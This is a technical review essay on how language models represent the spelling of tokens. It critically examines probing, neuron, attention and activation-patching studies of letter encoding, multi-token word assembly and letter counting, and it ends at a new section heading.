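The words "listen", "silent" and "enlist" contain the same six letters. If an embedding encoded only which letters a token contains, letter-presence probes would be perfect on all three words, but an N-th-letter probe could not distinguish them.

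Acharya and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict the letter at a given position from a word's length and its unordered set of letters. It predicted the first letter correctly for about 46% of words and the last for about 55%, partly because English words tend to begin and end with certain letters. When the position varied, it was right only 17% of the time, though a more flexible classifier would probably do somewhat better.

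The two kinds of score also have different baselines. Guessing is right 50% of the time on balanced letter-presence data but only about 4% of the time among 26 equally common letters. An N-th-letter probe with a modest score can therefore be extracting more information. If it is right half the time, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the mutual information between its answer and the true letter:

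$$I \ge \log_2 26 - H(0.5) - 0.5\,\log_2 25 \approx 4.70 - 1 - 2.32 = 1.38 \text{ bits}$$

Here $H(0.5)$, which equals one bit, is the uncertainty about whether the probe is right. Because some letters are more common than others, the bound drops to about 0.9 bits. A letter-presence probe that is right 84% of the time, with false positives and false negatives equally likely, extracts only $1 - H(0.16) \approx 0.37$ bits about its letter.

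Hiraoka and Inui's way of numbering the letters may also make later letters harder to predict. Suppose an embedding encodes that a token ends in "-ing". The *i* is the fifth letter of "walking" but the sixth of "spelling", so a probe for the fifth letter can use the ending only if it can also infer the token's length. The falling scores therefore show that the order of the letters is hard to read from the embedding, but the letters themselves may still be encoded there.

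### Following the letters through the layers

For the layer-by-layer experiment, Hiraoka and Inui used the same kind of probe on hidden states. To probe for the third letter of *token*, they gave the model the worked examples followed by *token : t o*. The probe's input was the vector at *o*, where the model has to predict *k*. For the first letter, it was the vector at the colon.

In LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, probe accuracy peaked twice across the layers. Probes on early layers predicted letters moderately well. Accuracy then declined before rising in later layers, until the probes were almost perfect for all five letters. Amber had no early peak, and its later rise was smaller.

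To locate the breakthrough, Hiraoka and Inui calculated the gain in accuracy from each layer to the next, averaged over the second to fifth letters. In LLaMA3-8B, the breakthrough came at a relative depth of about 0.45, or roughly layer 14 of 32. When they replaced the spaces between letters with slashes, it stayed at about the same layer, and Amber's rise in accuracy became clearer. Accuracy kept rising after the breakthrough, especially in the last two layers.

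They interpret the curve as a sequence of stages in which the model identifies the task as spelling in its middle layers and then, in its last layers, may act "more like a character-level language model".

### Why the curve has to rise

The high accuracy at the end of the curve would occur wherever the model stored its spelling knowledge. Leaving out a rescaling step, the model's score for letter $c$ as the next token is

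$$z_c = u_c^\top h^{(L)}$$

where $h^{(L)}$ is the last layer's hidden state at the output position and $u_c$ is a learned vector for that letter. A linear probe with the weights $u_c$ would make exactly the model's own choice among the letters. If a model spells well, its last layer must therefore contain the next letter in a readable form. Hiraoka and Inui point out that the probes' final accuracy closely matches the model's own, and they take this as a sign that the method is valid. The same match means that the end of the curve adds nothing to what the model's spelling already showed.

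The start of the curve is also constrained, most clearly for the first letter. Before the first layer, the vector at the colon is just the colon's embedding, which is the same for every token being spelled, so no probe can read the first letter from it. Accuracy at this position must therefore start low and end high for any model that can spell, and only the shape of the curve in between is informative.

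The letters already written make later letters easier to guess. After *t o k e*, few continuations are plausible in English, and attention can bring those four letters to the output position in any layer. A probe could predict *n* fairly often from them without any information from the token itself. A probe trained only on the written letters could measure this advantage, but Hiraoka and Inui report no such baseline. The advantage should be greatest for the fifth letter and cannot exist for the first.

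The sudden drop after the embedding in LLaMA3 and Gemma may also be a result of where the probes read. The first point on the curve appears to be the score for the token's own embedding, whereas all later points come from the output position. If so, the scores before and after the drop come from different positions, and the drop would occur even if the vector at the token kept all the information about its letters. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the first layer may disrupt letter information. But if the first point also came from the output position, the vector there would contain no information about the token for the first layer to disrupt.

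### Three explanations for the breakthrough

At least three kinds of model would produce a breakthrough at layer 14. In one, the embedding contains the full spelling and attention copies the next letter to the output position in layer 14. In another, the early layers build up the spelling at the word position before attention copies it. In the last, attention copies only the token's identity, and the layers that follow use it to look up the letter. Probes for a letter would give these results:

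| Where the spelling comes from | Word position, embedding | Word position, layer 13 | Output position, layer 13 | Output position, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding | readable | readable | not readable | readable |
| Early layers at the word position | not readable | readable | not readable | readable |
| Later layers at the output position | not readable | not readable | not readable | readable |

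The two columns for the output position are the same in all three cases, so Hiraoka and Inui's layer probes cannot distinguish the cases. Only the last case clearly fits the claim that the upper layers store the spelling.

The missing experiment is to train the same N-th-letter probes on the vector at the token's own position, in every layer, and test them on held-out tokens. That vector comes before the colon and the written letters, so attention cannot bring those letters into it. The model also doesn't predict letters at that position, so the vector doesn't have to contain the next letter.

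### Evidence from neurons

Hiraoka and Inui also looked for the individual neurons that matter for spelling. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward part, after its activation function. To estimate how much a neuron $w$ contributes to the correct letter $c$ for an input $x$, they used

$$\text{Attr}(w \mid c, x) = \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_{c,x}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

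where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P_{c,x}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. The calculation raises the activation from zero to its normal value in $m = 20$ steps and measures at each step how sensitive the probability is to the neuron. The sum approximates an integral, so

$$\text{Attr}(w \mid c, x) \approx P_{c,x}(\bar w) - P_{c,x}(0)$$

If the model gives *k* a probability of 0.70 normally and 0.60 with the neuron switched off, the neuron's score is about 0.10.

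For each letter position, they computed these scores on 1,000 tokens. They called a neuron a knowledge neuron if it was among the top 1% for at least 75% of the tokens. These neurons were concentrated in the middle layers and near the end. For the first letter, most were in the middle layers, and for later letters the peak near the end was more prominent. The middle peak was loosely aligned with the breakthrough, as both came around mid-depth in LLaMA3 and later in Gemma.

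But the 75% rule selects neurons that are unlikely to store the spelling of particular tokens, because the correct third letter varies from token to token and no letter is correct for anywhere near 75% of them. A neuron that helps with so many different answers must do something useful for all of them, such as making the model output a single letter or helping it find the token it has to spell. The peak in the middle layers could therefore show where the model recognises the task.

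A separate analysis found neurons associated with each letter of the alphabet, mainly in the near-final layers. These neurons may only raise the probability of writing a letter that the model has already identified.

In LLaMA3-8B, Hiraoka and Inui then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position, out of more than 450,000 in the model. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and substantially more from the third onwards. They interpret this as evidence that the model gets early letters from the embedding and predicts later ones from context.

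The experiment shows that the model uses these neurons, but it is weak evidence for the interpretation because the model is already less accurate on later letters. If the correct letter's score is closer to the other letters' scores there, the same amount of damage will change more answers. Hiraoka and Inui also don't report comparing these neurons with 100 random neurons of similar activity, or testing whether the model could still do other tasks.

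### Evidence from attention

Attention provides better evidence about the breakthrough. For each layer, Hiraoka and Inui took the attention weight from the token, the colon and the written letters to the token being spelled, and averaged it across all attention heads and 1,000 tokens that the model had spelled correctly. They excluded the weight on the marker at the start of the text because it would have distorted the comparison.

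In three of the four models, the layer with the most attention to the token was the breakthrough layer. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even if both layers were always among the same ten middle layers, three or more matches in four models would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. In the fourth model, Amber, the two layers differed, and attention to the token was also lower overall.

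Hiraoka and Inui suggest that accuracy improves at this point because the model attends to the right token. This supports the idea that the breakthrough occurs when information reaches the output position from the word position. If letters become readable at the output position just when attention to the word position is strongest, the word position already held something needed to name them. That could be the letters themselves or only the token's identity, since an attention weight does not show what information a head copies.

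Chanin and colleagues' finding that the first letter moves to the output position partway through Gemma-2-2B also fits this account.

### Probes at the word position

Acharya and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They trained linear probes for the first and last letters of words on 12 layers of each of their 16 models. They probed both the word position in a neutral sentence and the output position. Each task had 800 examples, and no word appeared in both the training and test data.

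The following averages are for prompts without worked examples. They come from adding the published margins to the score of the classifier given only a word's length and its set of letters. The embedding values are approximate.

| What the probe reads | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the length and set of letters | 46% | 55% |
| Word position, embedding | 73% | 78% |
| Word position, best layer | 97% | 86% |
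| Output position, no question | 89% | 66% |
| Output position, with the question | 99% | 90% |

For the last letter, the embedding accounts for about 73% of the probe's margin at the word position. For the first letter, it accounts for a little over half, and intermediate layers add the rest. Layers therefore add readable letter information, some of it at the word position even when the model isn't asked to spell.

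At the output position, the curve for the last letter resembles Hiraoka and Inui's. Accuracy first peaks at about 10% of the model's depth, falls, and rises again in the second half. Acharya and colleagues suggest that attention causes the early peak by carrying the spelling to the adjacent position. The early peak is similar in models of all sizes, but the later rise is much stronger in large models.

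The later rise in probe accuracy may reflect more than copying information from the word position. In Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, the probe was about 98% accurate at the output position and 89% at the word position. In Qwen3-0.6B, it was less accurate at the output position (80% against 85%). Large models may compute something new in response to the question, combine letters from several tokens, or only convert information into a form that a linear probe can read. Acharya and colleagues leave this open, and they did not try MLP probes at the word position, which might have found more information there.

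They also tested whether a question changes what the model encodes at the word itself. The probe was 6.2 points more accurate on the last letter when *The last letter of* came before the word than in the neutral sentence. But just changing the neutral sentence's *The word* to *In the word* raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. So the worked examples in a spelling prompt probably do not add much letter information at the word position, although they did not test that directly.

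Hou and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of a model Hiraoka and Inui used. Their linear probes used the hidden state at a text's last token to predict how often each letter occurs in the text. For whole words, the probes' scores rose sharply within the first two or three layers. Part of this rise may come from attention collecting letter information from a word's earlier tokens. Still, it suggests that much of the letter information that layers add at the word's position is there well before the middle of the network.

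These results support Hiraoka and Inui's claim that embeddings lack part of the readable spelling. They count against the stronger claim that the upper layers store most of it, at least for the first and last letters. The letters in between are untested, because Acharya and colleagues tested for letters at numbered positions only at the output position. Their figure for last letters in the embedding may be too high, since a test word can end in the same token as a training word.

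### Can a linear probe read letters from embeddings?

Hiraoka and Inui explain in a footnote that they chose MLP probes because a linear classifier was "incapable" of extracting letters from embeddings. This seems to contradict Watkins and Bloom's finding that GPT-J has a linear direction for each first letter.

The footnote gives no figures. It cites Kaushal and Mahowald, but their paper does not mention trying linear probes, as Watkins and Bloom had noted. An earlier version of *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* makes the footnote's claim without a citation, so the claim presumably rests on Hiraoka and Inui's own trials.

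The most obvious difference is that only Hiraoka and Inui evaluated on held-out tokens. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the near-perfect first-letter accuracy for GPT-J.

The choice of tokens probably widened the gap. Watkins and Bloom included short tokens, which are easier to probe, and capitalised variants, which have similar embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui excluded both.

In both studies, identifying the first letter meant choosing among 26 options, so a difference in task cannot explain a failure on that letter, though it could explain one on later letters. Watkins and Bloom say only that linear probes can classify second and third letters "with varying degrees of success", without giving accuracies.

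Differences between the models could also matter, since GPT-J is older and has a smaller vocabulary than LLaMA3, Gemma or Qwen. But the newer models' embeddings probably contain some linearly encoded letter information. Acharya and colleagues' linear probes worked on average at the embedding layer of 16 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and members of the Gemma-2 and Qwen3 families. McLaughlin and colleagues' linear probes for speech sounds also worked on the embeddings of a small Llama 3 model.

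The linear probes in Hiraoka and Inui's trials may simply have been poorly trained. Acharya and colleagues, whose probes learned from only about 530 words at a time, rescaled every entry of the vectors to the same spread and penalised large weights. Hiraoka and Inui describe neither step. If the entries of an embedding are very small, a linear probe trained without rescaling can learn so slowly that it appears to fail.

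Both findings could also be partly right. A model might encode which letters a token contains, and which letter comes first, along single directions, but encode the order of the other letters in a way that only an MLP probe can read. To test this, one could train linear and MLP probes on the same tokens from GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B, then compare how well they predict each of the first five letters of held-out tokens.

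## What hidden states keep of a word split into several tokens

Hiraoka and Inui tested only single-token words. LLaMA2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, so information about the letters of "north" can reach the word's last token only through attention.

Several experiments show that early layers combine the pieces into something like a single word at that position, and that the pieces become harder to identify there. None of these experiments tested whether a model discards a word's spelling once it has recognised the word, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

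### Probing for neighbouring tokens

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to find out which tokens can be read from a hidden state. Separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one, choosing from the whole vocabulary. At *astern*, the last token of *northeastern*, the probes for the current and three previous tokens should predict *astern*, *he*, *ort* and *n*.

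They trained these probes for every layer of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on about 428,000 tokens from the Pile. They tested the probes on multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles and on names, such as "Star Wars", in factual prompts.

In both models, the probes' accuracy at predicting the current token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a word or name. According to the paper's project page, the drop in LLaMA2-7B occurs at around layer 10 of 32. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. Feucht and colleagues call the sharp drop at the last token "token erasure" and see it as a trace of a process that turns groups of tokens into units of meaning.

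They considered whether the probes had been trained on too few such names, but sequences from names were about as frequent in the training sample as other sequences. Another possible explanation is that the model moves a token's identity to different directions once a word is complete. They trained each probe on all kinds of tokens together, so it would fail in that case, while a probe trained only on last tokens might succeed.

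Feucht and colleagues also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. It is based on how much the probability of the correct token $x_{t+i}$, as predicted from position $t$, falls between layers 1 and 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}\!\left(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(1)}\right) - P^{(9)}\!\left(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(9)}\right)$$

A sequence scores highly if these falls are large for tokens inside it and small for tokens before it. In the Wikipedia articles, this method picked out about 1,800 sequences for LLaMA2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. But it found only 1.6% of all the multi-token words, partly because it lists only sequences that occur more than once. For LLaMA3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it picked out were words or names. So erasure is an average tendency that individual words may not show.

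### How early layers assemble a word

Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the merging of tokens into words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into *Libert* and *arian*.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the process in more detail, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. They first tested whether words can be told apart from nonwords by their hidden states, using 10,000 English words of two to four tokens. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping endings such as *ing* at the end. A classifier that compares each hidden state with its four nearest neighbours was 89% accurate on the last token at layer 13. It was only 61% accurate on the second-to-last token of longer words, so the distinction depends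 on the word being complete.

They then tested whether the last token's hidden state identifies the word. They artificially split single-token words, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and checked whether the hidden state at *ts* was closer to the embedding of *cats* than to any other. They did the same for words with a typo. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so for these they used a method called Patchscopes. They replaced *X* in the prompt *Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)* with the last token's hidden state, and counted a success if the model wrote out the whole word.

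| Words | Best layers | Success there | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, split artificially | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single tokens, with a typo | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer always splits | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers information from the earlier tokens and that the feed-forward parts then retrieve the word from a kind of inner lexicon. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2, and much less in later layers. To test the feed-forward parts, they split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing*. Then, in about 5% of layers, they deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the full word. The share of words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

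*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the start of this process to layer 1 of LLaMA2-7B (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0). It measured success by the cosine similarity, in layer 30, between the hidden state of a split word's last token and that of the same word as a single token. *po* + *or* reached 0.91 with "poor", but *err* + *or* reached only 0.48 with "error". Both splits end in *or*, so only information from the first token can explain the difference.

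Copying layer 1's attention output at *or* from a successful word into a failed one moved the failed word's state 53% of the way towards the successful word's. For pairs that share the first token instead, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention passes on something specific to the earlier token, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models, though in some it was spread over as many as ten layers.

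They reject the idea that the feed-forward part looks the word up, because the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the feed-forward output in layer 1 from zero to its normal size. But a smooth rise doesn't rule out a lookup, since adding half of a stored vector would also produce an intermediate result.

Whether the model combines the tokens into one word also depends on where the word is split. After *ad* + *vanced*, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after "advanced". After *advance* + *d*, it predicts "raft", apparently treating the *d* as the start of "draft".

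### Recovering words from single characters

The reverse case is a model that receives every letter separately. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, cut multiple-choice questions into single characters and gave them to models trained on ordinary tokens. To find out whether the models put the words back together, they compared the hidden state at each character with the embedding table and took the five best-matching tokens. The recovery score at layer $\ell$ is

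$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens that the question would normally contain and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all tokens found in this way at any character.

The table gives the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Highest recovery score | Where recovery occurs |
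|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% | early layers, then stays high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% | more gradually |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% | partly early, mostly in middle to late layers |

The score could count a token found in an unrelated part of the question. When Yang and colleagues counted a token only if it was found within its own characters, the scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern across layers.

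They tested whether the models need the recovered words by subtracting each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the subtraction started in early layers and hardly at all when it started in late ones. They conclude that the models use recovered words in early layers. But starting earlier also changes the hidden states in many more layers, which should lower accuracy more whatever the direction represents, and they report no control with random directions. They also measured recovery with the input embeddings but subtracted directions taken from the output embeddings, which are a separate table in Qwen2.5-7B.

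When Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers, recovery scores fell in all three models. In one example, they blocked attention only within "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, close to those of "Rome" (0.17) and "Berlin" (0.12). The model still favored capitals, and later positions could still attend to all six letters of "France", but access to the separate letters evidently didn't make up for the failure to combine them into a word.

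But recovery doesn't fully explain how well a model handles single characters. Qwen2.5-7B recovers fewer words than Llama-3.2-3B but loses far less accuracy. Mistral-7B's recovery curve is similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, yet its accuracy falls from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the level of random guessing among four answers.

### Why losing tokens need not mean losing letters

A probe for token identity can fail even when every letter can still be decoded. LLaMA2-7B's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into *Hawai* and *i*, but "hawaii" into *ha*, *w*, *ai* and *i*. Suppose that after a few layers, the hidden state at the last position is the same in both cases and represents the word and its six letters in order. No probe could then tell from it whether the preceding token was *Hawai* or *ai*. A letter probe could still identify all six letters, because the only information lost would be where the tokenizer split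 the word.

Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test suggests that the last position keeps enough information to identify the missing pieces. To write out *un*, *h* and *appiness* from the single vector at *appiness*, the model must recover the first two tokens from that vector. But the test worked best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, before the drop that Feucht and colleagues place around layer 10, and success declined in later layers. That decline may only mean that later hidden states differ too much from the embeddings a model normally receives as input. Since the model only had to repeat words, the test doesn't show that it could spell them from the same vector.

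If the hidden state of a word split into several tokens resembles that of the same word as a single token, it may also encode similar letter information, which probes can read from single tokens. But even a cosine similarity of 0.91, as for "poor", leaves $1 - 0.91^2 \approx 17\%$ of the vector's squared length unexplained. Letter information could account for less than that, so two states this similar can still differ in what a letter probe can read.

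*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts give a transformer different hidden states, so in that sense no information about the text is lost. The paper also gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those states. As with random embeddings, though, this doesn't mean that a simple probe or a later layer can extract the letters.

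Existing letter probes give only indirect evidence. Hou and colleagues probed for letter counts at a word's last token, and scores for ordinary words rose early and then stayed stable, including in the middle layers. Acharya and colleagues read letters both from a word's last token and from the average over all its tokens. The last letter was easier to read from the last token (31 points above their baseline, against 18 for the average), while the first letter was easier to read from the average. The two readings are identical for a single-token word, so the difference must come from words of several tokens. This suggests that letters are easiest to read near the token that contains them, but Acharya and colleagues did not analyse split words separately.

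A model that has to spell a word doesn't depend on the word's last position. The vectors at *n*, *ort* and *he* remain available to attention from every later position, and erasure is weaker in these vectors than in the last one. The second token of a word may largely ignore the first after layer 2, but that is little evidence of where a later output position attends when the task is to spell.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found some attention heads that copy text token by token and others that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole units of meaning. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. Models therefore use individual tokens when the exact text matters, as it does in spelling.

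### What a letter probe would have to show

A decisive probe would read the last token's hidden state in every layer and predict letters that this token does not contain. Busigin and Pinter's word pairs would suit this well. "Poor" and "error" both end in the token *or*, so the probe could not infer the first letter, *p* or *e*, from the last token's identity alone.

To rule out memorisation, the test words would need first tokens that are absent from the probe's training data. The probe should also be trained only on the last tokens of split words, so that it can adapt to any change in how the model represents a completed word. An MLP probe alongside the linear one would show whether the letters are still encoded but harder to read.

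If assembly discards spelling, a letter probe's accuracy at the word's last position should rise when attention brings in the first token, then fall in the layers where the token probes fail. If accuracy stays high in those layers, the model has kept the letters and lost only the token boundaries. If accuracy never rises, the letters never reached the last position in a readable form, so assembly could not have discarded them there.

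Even a clear fall would not show that the model has lost access to the spelling. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask the model to spell split words while preventing all later positions from attending to any of the word's tokens except the last. If the model still spelled "northeastern" correctly, the state at *astern* would contain enough information to spell the whole word. If it got only the last six letters right, that would mean it normally gets the other letters from the positions of the tokens that contain them.

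## Counting letters and characters: information encoded, used and unused

To count the *p*'s in "apple", a model has to extract the letters from the word's tokens, add up the matching ones and move the total to the position where it writes its answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Ayan Datta and colleagues studied models that mostly fail at this. Probes could still recover the right count from the hidden states, and the researchers concluded that the models compute the answer and then suppress it in their last layers. The probes show that the hidden states contain much of what a model needs for counting, but the evidence that the models count, and that later layers suppress the result, is much weaker.

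### Models that answer without counting

Datta and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt for the base models was *The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is*, and the researchers took the most probable next token as the answer. They used 10,000 prompts, with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing scores 33%.

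The models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models did so mostly by answering "1". LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts, regardless of the word. Most of the instruction-tuned versions alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

Qwen and Gemma were worse at counting vowels than consonants, and did worse on words split into more tokens. A model that always answers "1" would show both patterns. Vowels are more likely than consonants to occur two or three times in a word, and words with more tokens tend to be longer, so "1" is less often right in both cases. These differences therefore reveal little about how the models process letters.

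### Reading the count at three positions

For each letter, Datta and colleagues collected 1,000 words without it, 1,000 that contain it once, 1,000 that contain it twice, and so on for as long as there were enough words. They trained a separate linear probe for each letter at each layer, with no word in both the training and test data, and averaged the accuracies over all letters.

For most models they report only the probes at the word's last token, which were over 80% accurate at most layers. For Qwen2.5-3B they compared three positions:

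| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | count within that token | over 90% in early layers |
| The word's last token | count in the whole word | above 80% |
| The output position | count in the whole word | below 80% |

Datta and colleagues infer that the model loses little information when it combines the tokens of a word, and more when it moves the information to the output position. The first inference is doubtful because the two probes it relies on have different tasks. A token is shorter than a word and seldom contains the same letter three times, so the single-token probe has fewer plausible answers. The second comparison is fairer because the probes at the word's last token and at the output position predict the same thing. It suggests that some of the information does not reach the output position, or reaches it in a form that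 a linear probe cannot read.

The probes' 80% is also hard to compare with the models' 33%. Few words contain two *q*'s, so a probe for *q* may only have to choose between zero and one, and guessing would be right half the time. A probe for *e* has to choose among more counts. Each probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples for a single letter, whereas the models had to answer without examples.

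### Who does the adding?

A probe trained for one letter can do the counting itself. Suppose the hidden state at "apple" only lists the word's letters, with a separate direction $d_{j,p}$ for a *p* in place $j$, and that all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A probe can add up the directions for *p*:

$$w_p = \sum_j d_{j,p}, \qquad s = w_p^\top h$$

For "apple", $s = 2$. To turn this sum into a choice, the probe can give each possible count $c$ the score

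$$z_c = 2cs - c^2$$

which is highest for the count closest to $s$. With $s = 2$, the scores for zero, one, two and three are 0, 3, 4 and 3. Each score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, and a probe without a constant term can obtain one from any component that all the hidden states share. A linear probe could therefore count perfectly even though the model had only spelled the word.

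Such a result would still mean that the hidden state keeps track of repeated letters. But the claim that a model "computes the answer" is true only if the hidden state contains the total, and these probes cannot distinguish a total from a list.

The letter comes before the word in the prompt, so the model could in principle count only the *p*'s when it reaches "apple". This offers a way to test whether the probe detects the spelling or the answer. If the probe for *p* does just as well when the question is about the *a*'s, it is probably detecting the spelling. Another option is to train a single probe for whichever letter the question is about, then test it on letters absent from its training. Datta and colleagues report neither test.

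Word length may help the probes too, as it does in the letter-presence task, since the paper does not describe matching the sets of words for length. The advantage is probably modest. For example, a set could start with equal numbers of 5-letter and 12-letter words in which each letter has a 0.12 probability of being *e*, and then be balanced so that counts from zero to three are equally common. On that set, a probe that detected only length would be right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The probes' 80% accuracy is much higher, so they must also use something else, most likely information about the letters.

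### What the model would answer if it stopped early

To find out where the right answer gets lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method from a 2020 blog post. The lens takes the hidden state after an earlier layer and converts it into token scores (logits) as if it were the last one:

$$P^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $U$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling step before it. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, but it detects a count only if the count is already in the form that produces the right digit. *PatchLens* (2026) classes the lens as observational because it reads a model's internal state without altering it.

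Datta and colleagues applied the lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each step they calculated the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

For "distribution", if the model answers "1", this is the probability of "1" minus the probability of "3". They treated any widening of the gap as suppression of the right answer, and attributed it to these components:

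| Component | Suppression in Qwen2.5-3B | Suppression in LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part, second-to-last layer | about 4% | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| Feed-forward part, last layer | about 8% | about 7.5% |

The figures are averages and varied widely between prompts. Larger and instruction-tuned versions of the models had similar profiles.

### Why the gap has to widen

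When a model answers a prompt incorrectly, the wrong answer must have a higher probability than the right one at the final layer. In the early layers, the lens usually gives no digit much probability, so the gap between the two answers is close to zero. Venkatesh (2026) used the lens on five models that were counting repeated words in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, and no digit became the top prediction until at least 75% of the way through the layers. The gap therefore has to widen somewhere in the later layers, even in a model with no information about the count.

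The gap between the wrong and right answers can widen even when the right answer becomes more probable. Suppose that the last layer raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.50 and the right answer's from 0.10 to 0.23. The gap grows by 17 percentage points, although the right answer is more than twice as probable as before.

Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues report that its last layer raised the probability of the habitual answer, "1", by about 30%, but the suppression they attribute to that layer's two parts totals only 17%. If both figures are percentage points from the same prompts, the right answer must have gained about 13 points.

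A fixed bias toward "1" would also look like suppression. If the last layers added the same amount to the score of "1" in every prompt, this would lower the right answer's score relative to "1" when a letter occurs two or three times, but help when it occurs once. Qwen answers "1" almost every time, so nearly all its errors are on words where the right answer is 2 or 3. Measuring the gap only on errors therefore selects the cases where the bias hurts. Including words that contain the letter once would show whether the same components raise the right answer there.

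A right answer that leads at one layer and falls behind at a later one would be better evidence of suppression. The gap averaged over many prompts does not show how often that happens.

### Copying vectors between prompts

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Datta and colleagues paired a clean prompt, such as *The number of a's in apple is*, with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as *The number of a's in ada is*. They ran the model on the clean prompt and saved its internal vectors. Then they ran it on the corrupted prompt, replaced one vector with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the answer moved towards "1", the right answer to the clean prompt.

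Their measure of preference, $\Delta$, is the score of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average score of the two strongest wrong answers. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{\Delta' - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the preference on the clean prompt, $\Delta_0$ the preference on the corrupted one, and $\Delta'$ the preference on the corrupted one after the copying.

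Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one. If copying the output of one attention head raises $\Delta$ from −1 to −0.4, the restoration score is $0.6/3 = 0.2$. If copying lowers it to −1.3, the score is −0.1, which Datta and colleagues interpret as a sign that the head works against the right answer.

In Qwen2.5-3B, information moved from the letter and the word to later positions from the middle layers onwards. Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialises in this transfer, and most effects were below 5% and scattered over many layers. They suggest that this fragmentation leaves the output position with an incomplete count, which would fit the lower probe accuracy there.

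As further evidence of late suppression, they point to one head in Qwen2.5-3B with a restoration score between −10% and −15%. They place it in the final layer but label it layer 32, although Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. If the label is right, this head is not among those the logit lens implicated. The averaging method also exaggerates outliers, because it weights each score by its own size. For example, nine scores of 0.01 and one of −0.30 have an ordinary average of −0.02, but this method gives −0.23.

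The choice of prompts limits what we can learn about failures from patching. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which $\Delta_1$ was above zero, meaning the model scored the right answer higher than the average of the main alternatives. For a model that nearly always answers "1", the right answer to most of these clean prompts was probably 1.

Patching also cannot detect a component that adds the same amount to the score of "1" in both prompts. Copying its output from one prompt to the other changes nothing, so its restoration score is zero. An experimenter could instead test the suppression claim by weakening the suspected components on prompts that the model gets wrong. If they were suppressing right answers, those answers should emerge, and the model should do no worse on the prompts it already gets right.

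### Tests of suppression in other counting tasks

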